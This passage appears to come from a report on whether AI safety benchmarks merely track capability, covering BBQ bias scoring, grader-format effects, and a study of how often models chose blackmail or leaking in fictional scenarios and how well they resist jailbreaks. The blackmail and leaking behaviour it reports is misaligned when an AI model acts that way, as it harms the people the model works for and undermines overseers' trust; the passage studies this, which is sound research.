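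They also found that BBQ's accuracy score, which is supposed to measure bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result its score on the version of BBQ in which the facts are clear. The problem matters in practice because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

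Desai and colleagues' work also makes low correlations harder to interpret. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-written answers tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. A safety benchmark may therefore look independent of capability partly because of how it is graded. They add that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily make them bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't vary together.

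Wang and colleagues studied misconduct closer to the program's concerns. Among the first 21 models they tested, more capable models behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. When the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation went from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Both changes were too uncertain to establish a trend, and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all these findings exploratory.

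Models of similar capability could still behave very differently. Among the more capable models in the larger group, the safety score in these scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, where 1.00 means the model never chose blackmail or leaking. After the researchers adjusted for capability, the company that made a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in these scores and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues caution that their two knowledge tests may miss other abilities and that they can't say what caused the differences.

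If developers' choices are part of the cause, safety can improve a great deal without any change in general capability, as the program assumes. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in a safety method, then compare how often each chooses blackmail. The 2024 measure can help developers choose which benchmarks to test this way, but it can't replace the experiment.
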